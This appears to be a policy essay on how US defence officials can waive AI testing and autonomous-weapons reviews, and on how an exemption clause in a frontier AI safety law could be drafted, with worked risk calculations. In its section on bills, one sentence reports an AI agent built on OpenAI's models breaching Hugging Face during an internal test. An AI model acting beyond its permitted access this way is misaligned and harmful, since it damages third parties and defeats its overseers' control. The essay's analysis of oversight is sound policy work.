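*Governance as a "Blocker"*, a George Washington University law paper, makes the main legal criticism. It argues that Hegseth presented oversight and speed as a direct trade-off, and so turned oversight from the default into a negotiable exception. A programme manager who used to plan for six months of testing may now plan to ask for a waiver. The paper's abstract does not show that this has happened, but US states did much the same under the No Child Left Behind Act.

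A waiver can also come with substitute protections. For example, if a team cannot finish testing a model before deployment, it could restrict the model to low-risk tasks until the tests are complete. Jessica Tillipman, a specialist in procurement law, told WashingtonExec (2026) that the memo does not mention such compensating controls. The board could still require them, but it has not been instructed to do so.

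The paper's most practical objection is that the department has given itself more discretion while losing people who could exercise it well. Retirements, buyouts and job cuts have reduced the workforce that buys and oversees its technology, yet deciding which test a project can safely skip takes more judgment than requiring every test on a list. A government audit found that the office overseeing the military's responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*).

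The department could argue that a shortage of reviewers is a reason to drop reviews that achieve little. That is fair for duplicated work, but it does not apply to a new model that nobody has tested, because a short-staffed board will have trouble finding out what it would give up by skipping the review.

In the national security memorandum he signed on 5 June, President Trump asked for AI systems that are reliable, robust and controllable, and for the removal of unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment. Kane and Chaudhry note that he made no office responsible for ensuring the systems have those qualities and directed no money to it.

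They also question whether skipping tests will speed up adoption. Soldiers may defer too readily to a model that gives confident, precise recommendations. Or they may see it fail in ways nobody warned them about, stop trusting it and work around it, in which case the department would have met its 30-day target without gaining anything. Both effects are more likely when nobody has worked out how the model fails.

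According to Kane and Chaudhry, US forces used Anthropic's model Claude, through a targeting platform, to generate and rank about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran.

Companies' own restrictions used to provide another check. Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into contracts for AI services, so that suppliers cannot forbid military uses that the law allows. One can reasonably argue that elected governments, not companies, should decide how to fight. The law paper points out that the clause also makes the department responsible for managing risks that a supplier might otherwise have controlled. The department therefore has a greater need for its own safeguards, which the board can waive.

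### What the board has waived

No record of the board's individual waivers appears to be public, so outsiders cannot tell how many it has granted, whether it has refused any, or whether it has dealt mostly with duplicated paperwork or with safety tests.

The available evidence is indirect. Kane and Chaudhry criticize the strategy overall, but they credit the department with removing rules that should have gone long ago, and they say the board started that effort. They do not name a waiver. Their account also covers the 18 months to August 2026, and the board did not exist for about the first 11, so other officials must have removed some of the rules.

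Hegseth required a first demonstration of each project within six months, by early July. The department missed that deadline and said nothing about the projects' status, according to Kane and Chaudhry. MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management* reports that the department had announced the launch of Agent Network on 25 June. However, a launch does not show that a system works. The delay could mean that the board waived too little, or that no waiver could remove the main obstacles, such as a lack of skilled people or suitable data.

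The board is far less open than the Endangered Species Committee was in the Oregon timber case. The details of some military waivers need to stay secret because an enemy could exploit a description of an untested weakness, but that doesn't justify withholding the number of waivers and the kinds of requirement they covered.

### The review of autonomous weapons

The Department of Defense handles waivers for autonomous weapons more formally, under Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander can meet this requirement by assessing the situation and deciding to launch a weapon that then operates by itself, so a person does not have to control the weapon throughout an attack.

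Certain autonomous weapons need two rounds of approval by senior officials in addition to the ordinary weapons review. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), the under secretaries for policy and for research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve a weapon before formal development begins. The under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and the vice chairman must then approve it before the military can field it.

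The first round lets reviewers stop a weapon whose basic design leaves too little room for human judgment, before the department has spent heavily on it. The second lets them consider how the finished weapon performed in tests. With only the second round, reviewers would face the argument that helped the Tellico Dam, that stopping the project would waste the money already spent.

Any of these officials can ask the Deputy Secretary to waive the senior review in a case of "urgent military need". The Deputy Secretary outranks the officials whose review he waives, and he is not the one requesting the waiver. Hegseth's memo does not separate the roles of requesting and granting a waiver on the Barrier Removal Board. "Urgent military need" is a loose standard, but it requires a reason specific to the weapon, and a general wish to move faster would not obviously meet it.

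For years, nobody outside the department could tell whether officials had used this power. In 2019, seven years after the department first issued the directive, a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had been required to go through the senior review. The outlet wrote that this could mean either that no proposed weapon had met the conditions for a review or that the department had waived the review for any that did.

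Section 1061 of the defence act for 2026 requires the defence department to notify the congressional defence committees in writing within 30 days of a waiver for an autonomous weapon. The notice must give the reasons, describe the weapon and state how long the waiver should last. It must be unclassified, but the department can add a classified annex. An earlier act requires annual reports until the end of 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, including those that received waivers.

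The notice comes after the decision, so it can't prevent a mistake. That order is probably right in a real emergency, because a commander under attack cannot wait for a committee. The weakness is that Congress set no maximum duration for a waiver. Basumallik and colleagues also point out that the department does not have to send a new notice if a waiver outlasts the period it first gave. An emergency waiver could stay in force for years, as the border waivers have.

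It is also unclear whether the Barrier Removal Board can waive the senior review. The review exists only in department policy, and Hegseth made no exception for it when he let the board waive non-statutory requirements. The directive gives the waiver decision to the Deputy Secretary, who outranks the under secretary running the board, and this is a good reason to think the board cannot grant the waiver. But Hegseth outranks both, and his memo is more recent than the directive.

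The Defense Department must notify congressional committees of waivers issued "under" Directive 3000.09, according to the summary in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies. If the board excused a weapon from part of the review under its own powers, the department could argue that it owed the committees no notice. The committees might learn of the waiver from the annual report, but only months later.

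Some AI systems may not need a waiver because the review does not cover them. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the department needs to update its definition to count software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system in its own right. Software that chooses targets for many drones might not need the two rounds of senior approval that can be required for a single drone that chooses its own target.

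In his June memorandum, Trump ordered Hegseth to update the department's directive within 90 days, by 3 September 2026, and to review it every year. It is unclear whether a new version exists. Hegseth must brief the defence committees within 30 days of any change, but they cannot block it unless Congress passes a law.

Both chambers have considered doing that in the defence bill for 2027. The House committee's version would give the department a year to update its policy and require it to preserve human commanders' responsibility for the use of force. The Senate committee's version sets much more detailed standards. Putting them into law would take them out of the board's control and prevent a future secretary from simply rewriting them. But the Senate committee did not address the existing waiver for urgent military need, so it is uncertain whether the Deputy Secretary could still use it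 once the standards became law.

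## Writing an exemption clause for an AI safety law

Pentagon officials can waive many of the rules on military AI because Congress never put those rules into law. Congress is now considering laws for the companies that build *frontier models*, the most capable AI systems, and the drafters must decide whether to let anyone grant exceptions.

### What the current bills allow

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) gives nobody the power to exempt a named model or developer. There would be little need for such a power, because developers would not need permission to release a model. They would have to publish a report on its risks by the day of release. The largest developers would also have to hire a licensed verification organisation to judge how well they control *catastrophic risks*. These are risks that a model will help kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or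 cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

A developer meets the bill's standard if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This weighing is part of the ordinary rule, and the developer does it first, whereas the Endangered Species Committee weighs benefits only after a wildlife agency has found jeopardy. ARI, an advocacy group, questions whether companies with a strong incentive to release risky systems should make that judgment. The verification organisation would partly address this concern by reporting at least every six months and alerting the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours of finding an imminent catastrophic risk, but it could not stop a release.

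The definitions in the FRONTIER Act exempt developers from the independent assessment unless they have more than $5 billion in revenue and have spent at least $10 billion on AI over three years. Representative Scott Franklin, a sponsor, argues in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Representative Jay Obernolte's office, that this spares smaller innovators unnecessary red tape. But a company that has spent $9 billion may well build a model as dangerous as one from a company that has spent $10 billion.

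A new Under Secretary of Commerce could by regulation raise these thresholds and the threshold of computing power above which a model counts as frontier, but could not lower any of them. The Under Secretary would have to take account of better algorithms, which are normally a reason to lower a computing threshold because they let developers build equally capable models with less computing power.

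The Secretary of Commerce can suspend a model with a final emergency order, but he must give the facts in writing, and the order lapses after 90 days unless he makes a new finding based on the facts at that time. A developer can ask him to lift the order, and he must answer within 14 days. He lifts it only if the danger has passed or the developer has met the criteria written into the order, so lifting it is not a waiver.

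Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar are negotiating a stricter law. It would let the government block the release of certain models judged unsafe, and companies could challenge that decision in court, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The negotiators had published no text by mid-September, so it was not yet known whether the bill would allow waivers. A court challenge differs from an exemption because the company would have to argue that the government had acted unlawfully, whereas an applicant for an exemption asks for permission to do what the rule forbids.

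A gap in a definition can work like an exemption that nobody has to request. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, another House bill, the Department of Homeland Security could order a developer to shut down a system after certain incidents, but only if the incident occurs "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" and the developer offers the system to others. Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the sponsors introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The bill might not cover that breach, because it began in an internal test involving an unreleased model.

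Two Senate bills would require developers to submit models to the government before release, and companies would have good reason to want that duty waived. Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal's bill would have the Department of Energy test the most powerful models before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Mark Warner's bill would require developers to give the National Security Agency their models' *weights*, the numbers a model learns in training and needs to run, at least 21 days before release (PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026)).

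Under Warner's bill, as introduced in the U.S. Senate (2026), a model counts as frontier if it performs well, or could be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public health. A developer can't avoid coverage by training more efficiently, but someone has to test the model to learn whether the bill applies.

### An invented law

Suppose Congress barred developers from releasing a frontier model until an independent evaluator had tested it for 90 days and found that it met a published standard. An exemption would let a developer release the model sooner. A developer refused an exemption would only have to wait for the evaluation to finish, so a strict exemption clause is easier to defend here than in a law that would otherwise stop a project for good.

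### Duties that nobody can waive

> The board may let a developer release a model before the evaluation ends. It may not waive the first 14 days of testing, which screen for help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and escape from human control. It also may not waive the developer's duties to secure the model, report incidents and disclose every danger it knows of.

A stricter law would allow no exceptions. It could be modeled on the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to H.R. 7109* (2024), which proposed that the Department of Commerce "may not promulgate or carry out any rule or policy to waive" the requirements of an unrelated bill. Such a ban leaves officials no discretion to abuse, but a developer with an urgent case would have to seek a legislative rider, which need not include any of the limits a board would face.

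The looser option is to make every duty waivable. If hackers were shutting down hospitals and a new model could repair the software they were exploiting, two weeks would be a long time to wait for screening. But a model that is good at repairing software may also be good at attacking it, and the screening would look for that ability.

Under the U.S. Code's *Waiver of provisions in event of natural disaster or imminent threat* (2014), officials can waive most of one set of historic preservation requirements in a disaster or security emergency, but not the section that makes agencies consider how a project would affect historic places. The screening would serve the same purpose as that section, since the board could shorten the investigation but not skip it.

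Congress should specify in the statute how long the screening lasts and what it covers, so that waivers like those in the SANDBOX Act can't change either. If evaluators put less and less effort into each screening while models become more capable, the duty to screen is probably becoming a formality.

### Who may apply

> Only the developer that trained the model may apply, and only for one version of it. The chief executive must sign the application.

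Hospitals or government agencies that want the model can give evidence, but they should not have a right to apply for an exemption, because they could not carry out its conditions or switch the model off.

Limiting an exemption to one version of a model keeps developers from using it to release modified versions that nobody has screened. Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, cover modified versions of a suspended model unless the Secretary decides otherwise. The wider coverage is sensible for a ban, which would otherwise be easy to evade.

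The strict rule would be unworkable if every minor fix needed a new application, so the evaluator could approve minor fixes without one. A developer that applied for a whole "family" of models, or whose minor fixes kept adding abilities, would be stretching the exemption.

### Who decides

> By day 21 of the evaluation, a board of seven must read the evaluator's report on the screening and decide whether to grant the exemption. If fewer than five members vote in favour, or the board misses the deadline, the evaluation continues as normal. No other official may direct the decision.

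The board must be quick. A procedure as long as the Endangered Species Committee's could take three times as long as the whole evaluation.

Requiring five votes instead of a simple majority reduces wrong approvals but increases wrong refusals. Suppose each member judges an application correctly 70 per cent of the time, independently of the others. A simple majority would approve about 13 per cent of the applications that deserve refusal and refuse the same share of those that deserve approval. If five votes are needed, the board approves only 3 per cent of the bad applications but refuses 35 per cent of the good ones. That trade-off is fair when a wrong refusal means a delay of at most 69 days and a wrong approval could kill people.

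The calculation fails if one person controls the votes. Congress could give board members fixed terms, but since 2020 the Supreme Court has narrowed Congress's power to protect officials from dismissal. The evaluator's report is a safeguard even if members can be easily dismissed, because they would have to explain publicly why they were overriding it. If the board never refuses an application, or its members give nearly identical reasons, the votes are probably not independent.

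The Endangered Species Act lets the Secretary of Defense compel an exemption. The case for copying this in an AI safety law is weak, because the armed forces can use a model without its developer releasing it to the public. If the Secretary thinks the country needs an early public release, he can give the board his evidence.

### The test

> The developer must show that the benefits of releasing the model now, rather than after the evaluation, clearly outweigh the added risk, and that releasing it to fewer users would not provide most of those benefits. The board must use the highest estimate of the risk that the evidence reasonably supports.

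The words "rather than after the evaluation" matter a great deal. Suppose a model will bring $50 billion of benefits over its life and $10 billion of expected harm. It easily passes the FRONTIER Act's test, because its benefits outweigh its risk. But if a 90-day evaluation would reduce the expected harm to $1 billion, and the delay would cost $2 billion, society would gain $40 billion from releasing the model at once and $47 billion from waiting. The board should then refuse the exemption, even if the developer truthfully says that the model does far more good than harm.

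A looser test would use the board's best estimate of the risk. Under the stricter wording, one pessimistic expert could block every application, and lawyers would argue over what the evidence "reasonably supports". But the stricter wording places the burden of uncertainty on the developer, which can most easily pay for more testing.

The completed evaluations would show whether the board applies the test properly. The board is supposed to exempt the safer models, so exempted models should fail the full evaluation less often than the rest. If they fail just as often, the board isn't selecting for safety.

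### The public record and secrets

> The board must publish the application when it receives it. When it decides the case, it must publish the evaluator's report and each member's vote and reasons. It may withhold technical details that would help an attacker, but not the risk estimates, the conditions or the expiry date. Members may not discuss the case privately with outsiders, including the White House.

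Companies would object that publishing even the application reveals when a new product is coming, and an attacker would like to know which models have had only two weeks of testing. One alternative is to delay publication. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer that supplies a model confidentially for security reasons can publish its risk report later if it gives the report to the government first.

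Delaying publication of the risk estimate is reasonable for a confidential release because the public is not yet using the model. A public release exposes everybody to the risk, so people should see the estimate by the time the release begins.

The bill's rules on redaction would also suit the board. A developer that redacts part of a report must describe and justify what it has removed, and give the government an unredacted copy. State attorneys general who have signed up to receive the largest developers' assessment reports can ask for a review of any redaction they consider too broad. If the redactions grow from case to case, or begin to cover arguments instead of technical details, the board or the developers are probably hiding information that doesn't need to be secret.

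### Conditions and expiry

> The developer must keep the model on computers it controls and be able to shut it down within an hour. The evaluation must continue, and if the model fails, the developer must withdraw it at once. The developer must insure against harm to others for an amount the board sets. The exemption ends on day 90 of the evaluation, whether or not the evaluator has finished, and the board may not renew it.

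The board could add conditions for a particular model, such as a limit on the number of users. Leaving all the conditions to the board would be more flexible, but a board under pressure could then require only what the developer already planned to do, and so obtain nothing in return for the exemption.

An exempt developer earns money during the evaluation, so without a fixed end date it has little reason to answer the evaluator's questions quickly. The ban on renewal keeps the end date fixed, but it may seem unfair if the evaluator is late. Congress could allow one 30-day extension if the evaluator certified that the delay was its own fault. It would then be worth checking whether evaluations of exempt models take longer than those of other models.

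If Congress also passes the FRONTIER Act, the exemption clause should expressly mention that bill's emergency-order section where it gives the power to withdraw a model. The bill makes its emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, except under laws that refer expressly to that section. Without the reference, a developer could argue that the board had no power to end an exemption early because of such a risk.

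### Review in court

> A state attorney general, a rival developer or anyone the release could harm may sue within seven days of the decision. The court must rule within 30 days and may suspend the exemption in the meantime.

An ordinary lawsuit would take too long to stop an exemption that lasts 69 days. The FRONTIER Act offers a partial model, because it would require a court hearing a challenge to an emergency order to set a schedule within ten days. But it sets no deadline for the ruling, which a challenge to a short exemption would also need.

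Including rivals is useful because a court may hold that a risk spread over the whole population gives no particular person the right to sue. A company that lost customers to a competitor while waiting for its own evaluation can show a definite loss.

A stricter law would suspend every exemption until the court rules. Any rival could then use up 37 of the 69 days by filing a weak case on the last permitted day. A looser law would leave the decision to the board on the ground that judges know little about AI, but judges would mainly check whether the board had followed its own rules. Developers that repeatedly gave up their exemptions just before a ruling would probably be trying to avoid a precedent.

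### One application in numbers

Suppose a developer asks to release a model immediately. Doing so 90 days early is worth $2 billion, but the model could contribute to a disaster costing $100 billion. What matters is the *added* chance of disaster, over and above whatever chance would remain after the evaluation. The expected harm is that chance multiplied by $100 billion, so early release breaks even when

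added chance = $2 billion ÷ $100 billion = 2 per cent.

The developer estimates the added chance at 1 per cent, which makes the expected harm $1 billion and the net benefit $1 billion. A board that accepted this estimate and only compared the totals would approve.

The evaluator is less certain. It thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the model is nearly harmless, with an added risk of 0.5 per cent, and a 20 per cent chance that it has a dangerous ability nobody has tested for, with an added risk of 10 per cent. The average is 2.4 per cent, so the expected harm is $2.4 billion and the board should refuse, even though the model is probably safe enough. Uncertainty does not always raise the average. If the added risk were equally likely to be zero or 2 per cent, it would still average 1 per cent. The average rises here because the bad case is so much worse than the good one.

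Uncertainty also makes testing valuable. If the board waits until day 21, the delay costs about $470 million and leaves $1.53 billion of benefit. Suppose the screening reliably shows which kind of model it is. In the 80 per cent of cases where the model is nearly harmless, the developer releases it and society gains about $1.03 billion after subtracting the expected harm. In the other 20 per cent, the developer finishes the evaluation and nobody gains or loses. The average gain is about $830 million, compared with a loss of $400 million from immediate release and no gain or loss from waiting the full 90 days. The screening could miss the dangerous ability nearly half the time and still be better than a full wait.

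The answer changes again when the harm falls on outsiders. Suppose the developer keeps $1.4 billion of the benefit as profit, its customers get $600 million, and the developer would go bankrupt after paying $5 billion in damages.

| Whose gains and losses count | Benefit | Possible loss | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everybody's | $2 billion | $100 billion | 2 per cent |
| The developer's alone | $1.4 billion | $5 billion | 28 per cent |
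| Everybody's except the developer's | $600 million | $100 billion | 0.6 per cent |

A developer that considered only its own money would therefore accept a risk 14 times higher than society should. This can happen without recklessness, because bankruptcy leaves other people to bear most of the loss.

At the other extreme, the board might ignore the developer's profit, since the people at risk do not share it. By that standard, even a 1 per cent risk, the developer's own estimate, is too high. Requiring insurance is a better solution, if anyone will sell it. At the evaluator's average estimate, full cover of $100 billion would cost at least $2.4 billion, more than the early release is worth, so the developer would drop its application. That much cover may be impossible to buy, but even partial cover would give the board a risk estimate from a company that loses money if its estimate is too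 low.

The developer could also release the model without permission and pay the fine. Under Hawley and Blumenthal's proposed testing programme, companies that do not comply would pay at least $1 million a day, according to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). At that minimum, 90 days would cost $90 million, a small part of the $1.4 billion profit. Defying an emergency order for 90 days would cost up to $900 million under the FRONTIER Act, which adds prison for wilful violations, and up to $1.8 billion under the AI Kill Switch Act. If the fine is lower than the profit, the developer can in effect buy an exemption that the board would have refused, so a court must also be able to order the model's withdrawal.

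### When a release cannot be undone

The risk lasts as long as people can use the model, but the calculation so far has treated it as a single event. Suppose the model has a flaw that creates a 2 per cent chance of the disaster each year, and the evaluator finds the flaw on day 90. If the model runs only on the developer's computers, the developer can shut it down. The chance of disaster over those 90 days was about 0.5 per cent, so the expected harm was $500 million, and early release was still worth it.

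If the developer has published the weights, people can keep using the model after the evaluator finds the flaw. Over ten years, the chance of disaster rises to about 18 per cent and the expected harm to $18 billion. Rivals may publish equally dangerous models during that time, and this one would then add little further risk. But the chance of disaster reaches 4 per cent, twice the break-even point, after only two years.

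A permit to build is easier to take back because the authorities know who holds it and where the site is, and an inspector can order the work to stop. This advantage ends once the builder does something irreversible, such as flooding a valley. At Tellico, the courts could keep the river flowing only until the Tennessee Valley Authority closed the dam's gates.

A model's weights are a computer file, and anyone who downloads them can copy them, run them without the developer's knowledge and retrain the model to remove its safeguards. Those copies still work if the developer deletes its own. An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act would bind the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly acts together with them, but not an unconnected person, perhaps in another country, who had already downloaded the weights.

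A release cannot be completely reversed, even if the model stays on the developer's computers. Thieves may steal the weights, users keep any weapon instructions they obtained before a shutdown, and other developers can train models on the model's answers. The FRONTIER Act would extend an emergency order to models trained this way, but normally only to those developed after the order. That is another reason to require the screening before even a limited release.

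Publishing weights also has lasting benefits, which is the argument for a looser rule. Researchers can study the model, and no company can later take it away from people who depend on it. Waiting for the evaluation would only delay those benefits. If people will use the weights for five years, a 90-day wait would take up about 5 per cent of that time, while a mistake could last the full five years.

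A developer might also argue that its weights add no danger because a rival has already published something similar. Sometimes that will be true, but if the board accepted the argument, one mistaken exemption would justify the next. The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk avoids a similar problem. It disregards information that a model provides if people can already get it elsewhere, unless the only other source is another AI model of the same general kind.
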